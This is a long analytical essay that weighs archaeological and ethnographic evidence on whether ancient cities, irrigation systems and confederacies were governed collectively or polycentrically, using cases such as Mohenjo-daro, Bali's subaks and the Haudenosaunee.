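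A coefficient of 0.44 still allows large differences. Four houses of 30, 40, 80 and 250 square metres would produce it. A town of 99 identical houses and one palace a hundred times as large would have a similar coefficient, 0.49, so we can't tell from the coefficient alone whether somebody ruled. In *Building Fairer Cities*, an essay for the general public in The Observatory, Green calls house area a "reasonable, but far from perfect" proxy for wealth. The sample of houses is also limited. Even with ten people per house, a city of 40,000 would have had 4,000 houses, and the excavated ones would be about eight percent of them.

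Other archaeologists think Mohenjo-daro had rulers. Shereen Ratnagar has argued that the Indus civilisation was a state, partly because common standards across such a large area are hard to explain without one. Jonathan Mark Kenoyer, who excavated for many years at Harappa, another Indus city, thinks several competing elites, such as merchants, landowners and religious specialists, shared power. In 2010 Massimo Vidale reinterpreted a group of buildings in the lower part of Mohenjo-daro as a palace. If he is right, the city only seemed to lack a palace because the ruins were misread.

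Ratnagar's inference from the standards is open to doubt. Brickmakers can copy a useful proportion from each other, and traders have their own reasons to agree on weights. Drains need more coordination, because they have to slope in the right direction along the whole street, and a household that builds over one causes trouble for everyone uphill. Neighbours could look after a single street, but keeping a grid of streets clear for several centuries suggests an authority with a wider reach, whether a council, an assembly or a king.

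Green's account includes such an authority. Nautilus reports that spending on public infrastructure may have helped to narrow the wealth gap, and other researchers have identified spaces where citizens could have met to discuss how to run the city. On this reading, Mohenjo-daro had collective governance and quite possibly a central administration as well, which makes it a much better example of a city without a visible king than of one without central administration.

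### Trypillia and Pingliangtai

The largest settlements in Europe around 4000 BC were in present-day Ukraine, where people of the Trypillia culture built "mega-sites" of up to about 320 hectares. Magnetic surveys, which can detect the buried remains of burnt houses, show hundreds or thousands of houses arranged in rings around an open centre. Maidanetske had nearly 3,000. Most houses were of similar size, and archaeologists have found no palaces or rich graves. Larger buildings stood at intervals along the ring streets, and many archaeologists think neighbourhoods used them for meetings.

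How much administration the mega-sites needed depends on how many people lived there at once. Some archaeologists estimate that the biggest held more than 10,000 people. John Chapman and Bisserka Gaydarska, who worked at the site of Nebelivka, have argued for a much smaller permanent population, or for a place where people gathered for part of the year. Ten thousand permanent residents would have had to settle disputes over land, waste and herds every day, while seasonal visitors could have dealt with many of those disputes in their home settlements. The ring plan was a large common project, but each household could extend it by building next door to the last one.

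Pingliangtai, a walled town in central China, is a clearer case of public works without visible rulers. About 4,000 years ago, its inhabitants fitted ceramic pipes end to end to carry rainwater away from the houses and out through the wall. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Water*, Chinese and British archaeologists reported small, similar houses and no sign of marked social differences in the cemetery. They concluded that the community had built and maintained the drains together. However, the town had only about 500 people, so most of them would have known each other, and all of them would have noticed a blocked pipe after heavy rain.

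### Similar works under rulers

Canals and raised fields appeared in societies both with and without rulers, so their remains are limited evidence of how a society was governed. An essay in Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, argues that people who revive ancient farming methods should pay attention to who held power over the farmers. Around Lake Titicaca, for example, archaeological discoveries suggest that the expanding Tiwanaku empire forced farmers to work raised fields between about AD 500 and 1100, according to Brewminate, a history website.

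Archaeologists disagree about who organized the raised fields around Lake Titicaca. Alan Kolata argued that the Tiwanaku state planned and managed the fields near its capital. Clark Erickson, who rebuilt fields on the Peruvian side of the lake with local farmers in the 1980s, argued that communities had created the system long before the state existed and could run it without one. Both may be right about different places and centuries, since farmers could have invented the fields and the state could have taken them over later.

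The case bears directly on La Mojana because Vieri's team took its work rate from Lake Titicaca. An estimate of the labour needed to move clay does not show whether the workers were willing neighbours or conscripts. Applied to the Titicaca fields, the method might well produce an equally modest estimate, which would likewise give no information about Tiwanaku's overseers.

Farmers of the Casarabe culture, in the lowlands of Bolivia, dug canals to drain flooded savannah and ponds to store water, which let them grow maize all year, according to the University of Exeter's *Archaeologists discover unique drainage and irrigation system*. A lidar survey published in 2022 found settlements of four distinct sizes. The two largest, Cotoca and Landívar, had big earth platforms and pyramids, and long straight causeways linked them to smaller settlements.

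Archaeologists often interpret several levels of settlement as several levels of government, with orders passing from the biggest site to the smaller ones. This is reasonable but not certain, since a large settlement may be a market or a place of pilgrimage. It also isn't clear that the leaders of Cotoca, if it had any, ever managed the canals. The towns flourished from about AD 500 to 1400, and people used one of the ponds between about 1250 and 1550, but Bower notes in *Here's how ancient Amazonians became master maize farmers* that the age of the drainage system as a whole is unknown.

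### What a missing palace can prove

Much of the case for societies without rulers rests on what archaeologists have not found, such as palaces. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find a palace if there had been one. Suppose that before digging, an archaeologist thinks a town is equally likely to have had a king or not. If 90 percent of digs in towns that had kings would uncover a palace, finding none lowers the chance of a king from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If only 20 percent would, the chance falls only to about 44 percent.

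Excavators can miss a palace because wood and thatch rot. Later buildings also cover earlier ones, as at Mohenjo-daro, where a Buddhist shrine from about two thousand years later stands on the highest mound. A ruler may live in an ordinary house or move between several. Even when the walls survive, there may be no sign that the building was a palace, which is why Vidale and Green can disagree about ruins that archaeologists uncovered a century ago. Texts would help, but nobody can read the Indus script, and neither the Zenú nor the people of Trypillia left any writing.

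By this standard, Mohenjo-daro is fairly strong evidence against a king of the Egyptian or Mesopotamian kind. Its builders used durable brick, excavators have uncovered hundreds of houses, and such kings usually wanted to display their importance to their subjects. It is much weaker evidence against a council of rich families, who would not have needed a throne room.

La Mojana is at the other extreme. Most of the deposits that archaeologists have studied there are household rubbish heaps, according to ICANH, and people have looted the burial mounds for gold since the Spanish conquest. Archaeologists could easily have missed a chief's house. The looters also took much of what might have shown how much wealthier the richest dead were than the rest.

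Finding a palace would not show who ran the canals either, because a king might have collected a share of the harvest and left the ditches to the villages, as many later governments did. Archaeologists need evidence from the canals themselves. If canals in many neighbouring blocks of La Mojana turned out to have been dug within a few years of each other to a common plan, central direction would become much more likely, though close agreement among neighbours could have produced the same result. Different dates, mismatched layouts and repairs at the joins would suggest that local groups had built outward until they met. Vieri's team has released its code so that others can measure field systems elsewhere, but researchers will also need to date those systems before they can distinguish a chief's project from a long series of bargains.

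## Did growing societies have to centralise, and did shared rule last?

The surveyed block at La Mojana held about 1,600 people, and Pingliangtai about 500. Someone who agrees with Wittfogel could accept that such small communities managed without rulers but argue that a society has to centralise once it grows. Simple arithmetic gives this argument some support.

### The strain of numbers

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The same formula gives the 4,095 agreements that 91 police agencies might have needed. Six people form 15 pairs, 12 people form 66, and 1,600 people form almost 1.3 million. If everyone has to reach agreement with everyone else, doubling the group roughly quadruples the work, while each person's capacity to listen stays the same.

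Johnson (1982), an archaeologist, named this strain "scalar stress" in *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*. He drew on experiments in which small groups solved problems together. In groups of fewer than six, decisions improved as size increased, and groups without a leader sometimes did better than groups with one. Leaders emerged most often in groups of about six. Beyond that size, members of leaderless groups agreed less and were less satisfied with the results. Johnson thought this might be because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

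The !Kung San, foragers in southern Africa who decide by consensus, provided a test outside the laboratory. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year. A camp of 100 to 150 had one about every two weeks, so a camp 2.5 times as large had between 6.5 and nearly nine times as many disputes. If disputes rose in proportion to the number of pairs of people, there would be about 6.3 times as many, and if they rose with the number of pairs of extended families, about 7.4 times as many. Johnson concluded that families, not individuals, were the units that had to agree. Two camp sizes and such rough dispute rates are too little evidence to choose between 6.3 and 7.4, but both are much closer to the observed increase than the 2.5 expected if disputes rose only in proportion to population.

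A group may be able to grow without a boss if families, rather than individuals, are its units. A camp of 125 people contains 7,750 pairs of individuals but only about 11 extended families, which form 55 pairs. Each family can settle its own view before dealing with the others. Johnson called this "sequential hierarchy", as opposed to the familiar kind in which a minority controls the rest, and admitted, "I do not know how it works." This process is probably slow, because each family may have to consult its members again when a new proposal comes up.

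Sequential hierarchy also has limits. In 12 societies of highland New Guinea, the largest political units averaged 875 people but only about four clans. They had influential "big-men", whose leadership was usually temporary. The region was prone to warfare, and its larger alliances were very unstable. Johnson expected a group that outgrew sequential hierarchy to either split up or acquire permanent leaders.

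The formula can exaggerate the problem because it counts every pair of people who could talk to each other, not just the pairs who need to. If each of the 63 housing platforms in the block at La Mojana had been home to one household, and all the households had needed to agree on everything, they would have had 1,953 relationships to manage. If they had lived along one canal and dealt only with their immediate neighbours, they would have had 62. The real number must lie in between, since a flood or a blocked outlet affects more than the nearest neighbour.

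### What large societies added as they grew

Large societies have more elaborate organisation than small ones. Johnson used data on 24 societies, ranging from 50 people to 20 million, and found that the number of kinds of political official rose closely with population (a correlation of 0.905, where one would be a perfect match). Population is therefore a good guide to organisation when we compare a village with an empire. It is a poor guide when we compare villages, because there was no relationship among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people.

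Researchers have since collected far more cases in Seshat, a database that records past societies' population, government, writing and much else, usually century by century. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues condensed 51 of its variables into nine and found that a single dimension accounted for about 77 percent of the variation among 285 polities. Polities with more people generally also had more territory, more levels of hierarchy, more developed government, and more writing and money.

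In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used the same data to study the order in which size and information systems developed. On average, polities first grew in population and territory. Then writing, texts and money developed faster than size, and after that size grew faster again. The researchers called the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. Iceland around AD 1000, which had an assembly and laws but no king, was near the first, and Upper Egypt around 2100 BC was near the second. They interpret this pattern to mean that a society can grow only so far before it needs better ways to store and exchange information.

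The thresholds are tentative. Shin and colleagues derived them mainly by inspecting graphs, and the pattern depends on a second dimension that accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Societies in the Americas fit the pattern badly. Of the six American regions in the sample, only the Inca heartland around Cuzco crossed the Information Threshold, and the sample omits the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, a city of more than 100,000 people in central Mexico. *The two types of society* largely replicated earlier findings about how societies cluster, using a different method, but it also relied on the Seshat database and so could not correct for what the database omits.

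Even if the thresholds are real, a society can cross them without concentrating power. A king can use writing to register subjects for tax, and a merchant can use it to record a debt to a stranger in another town. Coins let people trade without a palace to arrange the exchange. The Seshat results support the idea that large societies need more tools and institutions than small ones, but they don't show who controls those tools and institutions.

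### Irrigation systems of different sizes

Wittfogel's claim was about waterworks, so irrigation offers a more direct test. The anthropologist Robert Hunt compared canal systems by their size and by who had authority over them. He found no relationship between size and political centralisation in systems from 700 to 458,000 hectares, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards. The largest system was nearly as big as the whole projected network at La Mojana. However, a small sample can miss a real relationship, and Hunt next planned to collect more than 200 cases from about 20 countries.

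Merrey, in *Institutional Design Principles for Accountability in Large Irrigation Systems*, accepts that the size of an irrigation system doesn't determine who governs it. Nepal, Argentina and the United States have very large self-governing systems, while Indonesia and Sri Lanka have quite small government-run ones. But in countries with both kinds, the self-governing systems tend to be smaller. This need not contradict Hunt, since many farmer-run systems are probably below 700 hectares. Governments also choose which systems to build and may prefer big ones.

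The successful self-governing systems that Merrey reviewed resembled Valencia's, with smaller groups federated into larger ones and officials who answered to the irrigators. They also raised most of their own money, and some hired specialists for regular maintenance. Merrey thought public agencies funded by farmers' fees served farmers better than those funded by the state budget.

Users can have a say in government-run systems as well. Tang's 1992 comparison of 47 irrigation systems, which Merrey cites, found 14 government-run ones that let users help make the rules. These tended to do well on both maintenance and obedience to the rules. None of the government-run systems without such arrangements did well on both. So dividing systems into those run by farmers and those run by the state leaves out whether the people who run the canals have to listen to the people who use them.

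### How Feinman and colleagues measured autocracy

In their 2026 study, Feinman and colleagues asked that second question about whole societies. They used 40 observations of 31 polities, because they scored Rome in seven periods and three other places, including Angkor in Cambodia, in two periods each. For each observation, an expert on the place answered up to 27 questions, or "proxies", about the remains and any texts.

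Four of the six groups of questions concern the concentration of power: where people made the big decisions, who made them, whether anything checked the rulers, and whether public art and inscriptions glorified a dynasty. The other two concern inclusion: how easily ordinary people could gather and be heard, and how easily they could get information. Most answers score 1 if they point to autocracy and 0 if they don't, with 0.5 for some intermediate cases. For example, if people made decisions in a palace, the answer scores 1; an administrative building or temple scores 0.5, and a council hall scores 0.

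The team averaged the answers within each group, leaving out questions that had no answer, and added up the six averages, so the autocracy index runs from zero to six. If researchers can answer only four of a group's five questions for a site, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, the group's average is 0.625. This lets them compare a city that left thousands of inscriptions with one that left none, though the two scores are then based on different evidence.

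Feinman and colleagues compared the index with several features of each society. The table gives R², the share (from zero to one) of the variation in the index that a straight line fitted to the data accounts for.

| Feature | R² | Observations | More of it goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since farming became common in the region | 0.047 | 39 | No clear difference |
| Population | 0.112 | 40 | Slightly more autocracy |
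| Levels of civic and ceremonial hierarchy | 0.166 | 35 | Slightly more autocracy |
| Inequality in graves and valuable goods | 0.367 | 40 | More autocracy |
| Inequality in house size | 0.392 | 20 | More autocracy |
| Merit-based bureaucracy | 0.533 | 31 | Less autocracy |
| External financing | 0.537 | 40 | More autocracy |
| Rituals built around spectacle | 0.585 | 39 | More autocracy |

Growth may have made autocracy a little more likely, but did not make it inevitable. Across the polities, which ranged from thousands of people to tens of millions, population accounted for only about a ninth of the variation in autocracy. Teotihuacan scored as relatively collective despite its size, while some much smaller Maya cities were ruled by dynasties that built palaces and carved their kings' names in stone.

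External financing was a much better guide. It means income that rulers can control without the cooperation of most of their subjects, for example from mines, long-distance trade routes, royal estates or slave labour. Internal financing comes from taxes on local harvests, labour and markets. Rulers who depend on taxing farms have to find the farmers, persuade them to pay and keep them from leaving, which gives the farmers bargaining power.

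### How far to trust the correlations

The 31 polities are places that the participants happened to know well, not a random sample, and none is in Africa. Even with a random sample of 40 observations, the true R² for population could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about a third. The real uncertainty is greater because seven of the 40 observations are periods of Roman history, which are hardly independent of one another.

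The same experts also scored both sides of each comparison. An expert who already thinks of a city as despotic may be quicker to interpret an ambiguous building as a palace and an ambiguous ceremony as a spectacle. Two members of the team checked the scores for consistency, and all the participants later discussed them together. This should have removed some errors but not a shared expectation, and several of the researchers had spent years arguing that financing shapes government.

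The measures overlap, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. The index adds points for monuments to a ruler and for art about a dynasty. The ritual measure covers whether the ruler was the central figure and claimed to be a god, and the measure of external financing includes royal estates. A society with no visible ruler will tend to score low on all of them. This overlap could inflate the strong results, but it doesn't affect the weak result for population, which is the one that counts against Wittfogel.

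The correlations also do not show what caused what. A ruler may have become powerful by controlling a mine, or may already have been powerful enough to seize it. Feinman and colleagues describe feedback loops among outside income, concentrated power and inequality.

### Shared power with a central administration

The bureaucracy result matters most for anyone who wants to use these societies as a model. The team asked whether officials earned their posts, whether offices had a clear hierarchy and defined duties, and whether rules or the ruler's whim governed the bureaucracy. More collective polities scored higher. In autocratic ones, officials were more often the ruler's relatives and allies.

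A clear hierarchy of offices therefore counts towards the measure that is associated with shared power. Feinman and colleagues explain this through taxation. A government that collects a little from everyone, and spends it on things that keep people willing to pay, needs competent officials who follow rules. They point to Rome, where the change from republic to empire replaced elected officials with hereditary aristocrats loyal to the emperor. The republic had a central government, and it was more collective than the empire's.

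The study measured what kind of bureaucracy a polity had, not how much, so it doesn't show that collective polities had more officials or that every one had a large staff in its capital. But it does mean that we can't treat shared power as a sign that a polity lacked central administration. Mohenjo-daro, which scored as relatively collective, may well have had both a council and a central department that managed its drains.

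Few of the 27 questions concern the number of centres. One is whether a polity made decisions in one place or several, and another is whether it had one hierarchy or two, such as a government and a priesthood. Athens scored as relatively collective even though a single assembly made its most important decisions.

### Inequality without a state

Even if growth didn't force societies to concentrate power, they could become unequal without a state. In October 2026, Dongdong Li and colleagues published a study of 2,316 burials at 24 sites in China's Central Plain, dating from 7000 to 1500 BC. Ancient Origins' *Ancient Inequality Took Root in China Before the First States* explains that the researchers used the labour that went into a grave and its goods to measure the support a person could command from others. The bones gave evidence of health and, through chemical traces, of diet.

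Ancient Herald's *Central Plain China burials show inequality before states* (2026) describes a study which found that lasting inequality appeared long before the first states. It rose and fell sharply at different times, and neither more intensive farming nor a larger population could explain it. The researchers think some people gained better access to scarce goods, and through it to other people's labour. The article quotes them as saying that states later "stabilized rather than created" these differences. Graves are an imperfect guide to how people lived, since mourners may give a modest person a lavish burial. But the pattern covers more than 5,000 years, so a few unusual burials are unlikely to explain it.

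Pingliangtai, with its shared drains and similar houses, stood in the same region towards the end of that period, so the trend had exceptions. Farmers in the Carpathian Basin of central Europe held inequality down for some five millennia, partly by dispersing into smaller settlements, according to ScienceBlog's *How Ancient Europeans Kept Inequality in Check for 5,000 Years*. This is Johnson's other solution to scalar stress, in which part of a group leaves when the group becomes too big to agree. It requires somewhere to go, and it doesn't help people who depend on one large canal or one river.

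### Cities that lasted

Some collectively governed cities lasted a long time. Monte Albán, in southern Mexico, remained relatively collective for more than a thousand years, according to Gary Feinman and colleagues, and Teotihuacan did so for several centuries. Because any single case can be matched with a counterexample, Feinman and David Carballo compared 20 pre-Hispanic cities in Mexico and Central America, about half of them governed collectively and half more autocratically.

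Researchers measured how long each city remained the major city of its region. In the Field Museum's *Can We Learn from the History of Ancient Cities?*, Feinman wrote that cities with less concentrated power and wealth tended to last longer and cope better with competition. He described these results as preliminary. ClassiCult reported that a later study of 24 ancient Mexican cities linked longevity to collective government, investment in infrastructure and collaboration.

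Twenty cities, split into two groups of about ten, are too few for much statistical confidence, and the two studies come from overlapping teams working on the same region. Fertile land or a defensible site might have both helped a city to last and made it easier to share power. A city's age could also influence how archaeologists classify it, because one that stood for a thousand years had time to accumulate plazas, temples and wide streets, all of which can look like signs of collective government.

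The studies also measure how long a city lasted, and a city may outlast its form of government. Rome remained a great city as it went from kings to a republic to emperors. The autocracy index also changed at Angkor and at two Maya-area sites, Chiapa de Corzo and Altar de Sacrificios. If archaeologists had only the overall plan of such a city, they might attribute its whole history to whichever form of government left the best-preserved buildings.

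### Shared rule that ended

The Teuchitlán culture of western Mexico shows that shared rule could also end. Its people built round ceremonial centres in which a ring of platforms faced a central altar. The archaeologist Christopher Beekman has argued that separate family groups built the platforms and shared power, with none able to dominate the rest. The arrangement lasted several centuries and broke down around AD 500. The builders left no texts, so nobody can say with confidence whether the groups quarrelled, lost their trade, or faced a problem that no single group had the authority to solve.

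In 2020, Richard Blanton, Feinman and colleagues compared 30 premodern states and found that those with good government, which provided public services and did not concentrate wealth and power too starkly, lasted somewhat longer than the others but collapsed more severely. They paid particular attention to the Roman Empire at its height, Ming China, Mughal India and the Republic of Venice.

Their explanation is that people in a well-governed state come to rely on its roads, markets, courts and relief in bad years. When the state fails, all of these fail at once. Subjects of a despot who lives on mines and plunder may notice little beyond a change of ruler. The researchers also found that the collapses followed a common pattern, in which leaders abandoned principles their predecessors had upheld and then lost their citizens' confidence.

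Three of those four states had emperors, so they are weak evidence about societies without a centre. But they do bear on whether distributing benefits and obligations widely makes a society robust. The same ties that made people willing to pay taxes and obey the rules also spread the damage from the capital to the villages. Many independent centres might have contained the damage if each could have maintained its own roads and courts. If they had all depended on the same treasury, its collapse would have caused them all to fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

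Centralised societies were fragile too. The Mississippian chiefdoms of what is now the eastern United States repeatedly formed and broke apart. Quarrels over succession, wars and bad maize harvests were among the likely causes. More generally, Shin and colleagues suggest that societies sometimes collapse without an obvious external cause because they may have grown faster than their ability to handle information. The Seshat database is still too small to test this idea.

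### Slow survival and fast shocks

Long survival is good evidence that a city could handle recurring shocks. Suppose a dangerous flood strikes a city every 25 years. Over 500 years the city faces about 20 floods, and to have even a 50 percent chance of surviving them all, it needs an almost 97 percent chance of surviving each one. A city that lasted that long was probably either good at handling floods or very lucky, and luck becomes a poor explanation when many such cities last.

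The same reasoning partly applies to war. Tlaxcallan, a relatively collective state in central Mexico, held out against the Aztecs until the Spanish arrived. But outside threats can also change how a surviving society shares its wealth. McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, found that under less collective government, fortified settlements had more unequal houses than unfortified ones. In Southwest Asia, the Gini coefficient was 0.406 for fortified settlements and 0.299 for unfortified ones.

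We can learn little from this evidence about how societies handled kinds of shock they had never met, and even less about how quickly they responded. Seshat usually has one entry per century, and dating a canal to within 50 years is good precision in archaeology. A dispute that a council settled in an afternoon, or a panic that prevented any decision for a month, would normally leave no trace. Farmers can often see a drought coming for weeks, but a failure in a widely used AI model could spread within hours. If each of Johnson's families had to consult its members before the camp could act, even a wise decision might come too late.

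Historians know from written sources how the Roman Republic handled emergencies. Two consuls normally shared its highest office, and either could block the other. In a crisis, a consul could name a dictator, who took command for up to six months and was then supposed to step down. For a long time, dictators did so, but in the first century BC Sulla took the office without a fixed term, and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life.

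## Were these societies polycentric in Ostrom's sense?

Whether a society was polycentric depends on who could overrule whom. We know that one Roman consul could block the other because Romans wrote about it, but we have no readable records of such powers at La Mojana or Mohenjo-daro. Ostrom's eight design principles give archaeologists something more concrete to look for, although they don't define polycentric governance. A village that manages a single pasture could follow the first seven and still have only one centre.

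### What the eight principles leave in the ground

| Principle | What might survive | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Walls, field banks, canals that serve one settlement | A landlord marked out an estate |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, and fair shares of the work | Ditches suited to the soil and slope | Farmers dug sensibly under any government, and shares of work leave no trace |
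| 3. Users help to change the rules | A council house or open plaza | People gathered for markets, ceremonies or orders |
| 4. Users monitor each other | Houses within sight of fields and water gates | Neighbours saw thefts but had nobody to tell |
| 5. Penalties that start small | Almost nothing | |
| 6. Cheap local settlement of disputes | Perhaps a meeting place | People used it for something else |
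| 7. The government accepts users' rules | Almost nothing | |
| 8. Several layers of governance | Settlements or canals of several sizes | Officials passed orders down |

Public buildings are the most promising evidence for the third principle. Prosocial World's *Cooperation and Collective Action in Deep Time and the Archaeological Record* (2026) compares the round building where Athenian councillors dined together with the round council houses of the Muscogee, or Creek, in what is now the southeastern United States. The Muscogee put benches around the edge so everyone could see each other, and some of the houses held hundreds of people. But written accounts help us interpret both buildings, and without them we couldn't rule out that a large round room with benches was a temple.

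Some institutions need no building. If every document about Valencia's open-air water court disappeared, archaeologists could still trace the canals but would have little chance of discovering the court, its elected judges or the fines it imposed.

Nested settlement is easier to see, but archaeologists often take it as a sign of central rule, as with the Casarabe towns in Bolivia. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* describes southern Iraq in the fourth millennium BC, where 77 large villages, 18 still larger ones and five small centres surrounded the city of Uruk. The paper associates these tiers with bureaucratic government. On a map, Valencia's farms, canals and court would form a similar hierarchy, even though the farmers elect the people at the top.

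An excavation can provide some evidence for perhaps three of the principles: boundaries, fit to local conditions and layers. That isn't enough to recognise the kind of institution Ostrom described, because even the failures among the modern cases that Baggio and colleagues recoded had an average of 4.3 of the 11 principles in their expanded list. A canal system that lasted for centuries also can't serve as further evidence for Ostrom's principles if we infer its monitoring and graduated penalties only from how long it lasted, because that inference already assumes that long-lasting systems have them.

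La Mojana might have been polycentric, with neighbourhoods that managed their own fields and met to settle common problems. But a society run by a chief, or one whose neighbourhoods never met, could have left much the same remains. Without writing or some other record of the rules, we can say little more than that La Mojana was possibly polycentric.

### How Balinese farmers share water

People on the Indonesian island of Bali can still describe the rules of the subaks, associations of rice farmers who draw on the same water source. Subaks have existed since the 11th century and typically have 50 to 400 members, often from different villages. At their meetings, the members agree on when to flood and plant their fields.

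Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, describe several layers above the subak. One water temple serves a few subaks that share a weir or spring, and a larger temple brings together a dozen or more along a stretch of river. The elected heads of the subaks meet at these temples each year to coordinate planting. At the highest level, priests at a temple beside a crater lake settle disputes and approve new canals. A subak can fine a farmer who steals water or misses a meeting, and in serious cases cut off the farmer's supply or expel the farmer. The regional networks can also fine an entire subak or shut off its water.

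This arrangement covers most of Ostrom's principles, including some that excavators would almost certainly miss. Following them doesn't guarantee success. Stephen Lansing, an anthropologist who has studied the subaks for decades, found one whose harvests were falling because its irrigation schedules were disorganised.

The farmers have two problems, and solving one makes the other worse. If everyone floods their fields at once, those downstream may run short of water. If they take turns, rice is always growing somewhere nearby, and insects and rats move from field to field. When a whole area harvests together, the pests go without food for so long that they die, as Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*.

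*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets 1 and the downstream farmer, short of water, gets 0.6. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water but lose 0.3 to pests, so each gets 0.7. Planting together produces more rice in total, 1.6 instead of 1.4, but the downstream farmer would rather plant on a different date. The upstream farmer therefore has a reason to share, because letting through water worth 0.2 of a harvest when they plant together would bring both harvests to 0.8.

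Planting at the same time gives the two farmers a larger combined harvest whenever the loss from pests is more than half the loss from lack of water, because pests hurt both farmers and a water shortage hurts only one. The researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks which problem was worse. Consistent with the model, upstream farmers worried more about pests, and those in the middle and downstream worried more about water. In another survey, 39 of 40 farmers said their harvests were about the same as their neighbours'.

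Downstream farmers therefore have some power over their upstream neighbours even without a court. This is unusual for an irrigation system, and it makes Bali a favourable case for self-government.

### What the simulations add

In 1993 Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer simulated how whole subaks might coordinate. Each simulated subak copied the planting schedule of whichever of its four nearest neighbours had the best harvest. Brooks and colleagues write that stable clusters with common schedules formed in as little as eight simulated years and closely resembled the real temple networks. Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute that it was "almost impossible not to grow" such a network.

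That claim was probably too strong. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006) reanalysed the original model and found that the result depended on how pests behaved and how the simulated subaks made decisions.

The 2017 study simulated farms on a 100 by 100 grid, with each farm starting on one of four schedules at random. A farm's harvest was 5 − a/(0.1 + p) − bw, where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, w is the share of all farms on it, and a and b set the damage from pests and water shortages respectively. In one run, a was 0.5 and b was 9.6. At the random start, p and w are both about 0.25, so the average harvest is about 1.2. If the farms form blocks where all neighbours share a schedule, but each schedule still covers a quarter of the grid, the harvest rises to about 2.1. If every farm adopts the same schedule, the water shortage destroys the entire crop.

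Simulated farmers who copied their best neighbour came close to the maximum average harvest within about ten planting cycles, or five years at two crops a year. Copying a random neighbour worked less well. The simulated grid developed many small patches and a few large ones, and satellite images of six rice-growing regions showed a similar range of patch sizes.

Lansing and colleagues tuned the model to Bali, and they acknowledge that such patterns can arise for many reasons. Patches of wild vegetation in dry regions, which nobody governs, often have a similar distribution of sizes. The simulated farmers also have no meetings, temples or penalties. The model explains why coordination could be easy to reach and worth keeping, but we know that the Balinese made rules together because people watched them do it. An archaeologist who found only the patches couldn't tell whether the farmers had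 governed themselves jointly or just copied each other.

Events in the 1970s provided a rough test of the whole system. The Indonesian government took away the subaks' right to set schedules and told farmers to plant new varieties of rice as often as possible. Harvests rose at first, but within two years officials were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and pest outbreaks. Harvests began to recover only when farmers returned to planting together. The new rice and the heavy use of pesticides, which the government had also promoted, may explain some of the damage, but the recovery is good evidence that coordination mattered.

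Bali's geography limits how far we can generalise from it. Groundwater refills its rivers within a kilometre or two of each weir, so small groups of subaks can solve their problem independently of other groups. On a desert river, farmers who take too much may harm people far downstream whom they will never meet.

### Where were the kings?

Some historians and anthropologists think Lansing understated the role of Bali's rulers. In *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management* (2010), Schulte Nordholt used archives and fieldwork from the former kingdom of Mengwi to argue that large-scale irrigation had depended largely on the dynasty. Hauser-Schäublin, in *The precolonial balinese state reconsidered* (2003), also challenged the view that irrigation was democratic. Both critics think kings and lords helped to build dams, decided how to distribute water,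 settled disputes between subaks and used temple rituals to strengthen their own authority.

Hauser-Schäublin listed further disputes in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet’s paper* (2012), including whether the temples had aimed to control pests and whether Lansing had used historical sources selectively. One response to the 2003 article, *'Comment' on B. Hauser-Schaublin 'The Pre-colonial Balinese state reconsidered'* (2003), described the evidence of royal involvement as "a useful corrective" that did not undo Lansing's contribution.

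Lansing's side has earlier evidence, from inscriptions of the ninth to fourteenth centuries in which kings encouraged villagers to build irrigation systems and left them to manage the water. Mengwi's kings ruled several centuries later, so both sides could be right about different periods. Brooks and colleagues find the evidence that farmers created the system more compelling, but they think rulers could have taken it over and spread its methods.

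Whether Bali's irrigation was polycentric depends on whether a king could overrule a subak. Wengrow (2017), in *Avoiding the pestilence of the state*, points out that the egalitarian subaks existed within a hierarchical state. If a king collected taxes and settled only the quarrels that subaks brought to him, the subaks could still have been independent centres. If he could set their planting dates, they were closer to local branches of his government. Either way, the island had no single political centre, because several small kingdoms competed for land and followers. I consider Bali a good, though contested, example of polycentric irrigation. In the 1970s, a modern government suspended the subaks' independence by decree.

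### Confederacies and what they couldn't compel

Confederacies are clearer examples of independent governments working together. In *Premodern Confederacies*, Birch (2022) compares cases from several continents of separate groups that formed a lasting alliance, usually with a council of representatives. The members handled matters such as war and trade together but ran their own affairs. This arrangement fits the 1961 definition of a polycentric system better than what we can show about the excavated sites.

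The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, lived in what is now New York State. Five nations with some 20,000 to 30,000 people formed a confederacy in the later 1400s or the 1500s, after a long period of war with each other. Its founders created 50 titles for chiefs and distributed them so that every clan in every nation had at least one representative on the council. Clans extended across several nations, so chiefs from different nations could have obligations to each other as members of the same clan. The confederacy had agreed ceremonies and reparations to prevent a war if violence broke out between its members. Individual communities seem to have kept control of most trade.

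The council decided by consensus, so it could not force a nation to go along with the others. In January 1777, during the American Revolutionary War, the nations could not agree whether to stay neutral or side with the British. They symbolically covered the council fire, which suspended the confederacy. Each nation was then free to act as it wished, but they had no common policy on one of the most important decisions they faced.

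Consensus becomes harder with more members. If each is 90 percent likely to accept a proposal, and they decide independently, five nations will all accept it 59 percent of the time. The Muscogee confederacy, which also decided by consensus, had about 60 towns, and under the same assumptions 60 towns would all accept a proposal less than once in 500 attempts. Its chiefs did not decide independently, since they met to persuade each other, and some towns had higher standing. But persuasion had limits there too, and in 1813 the Muscogee fell into civil war.

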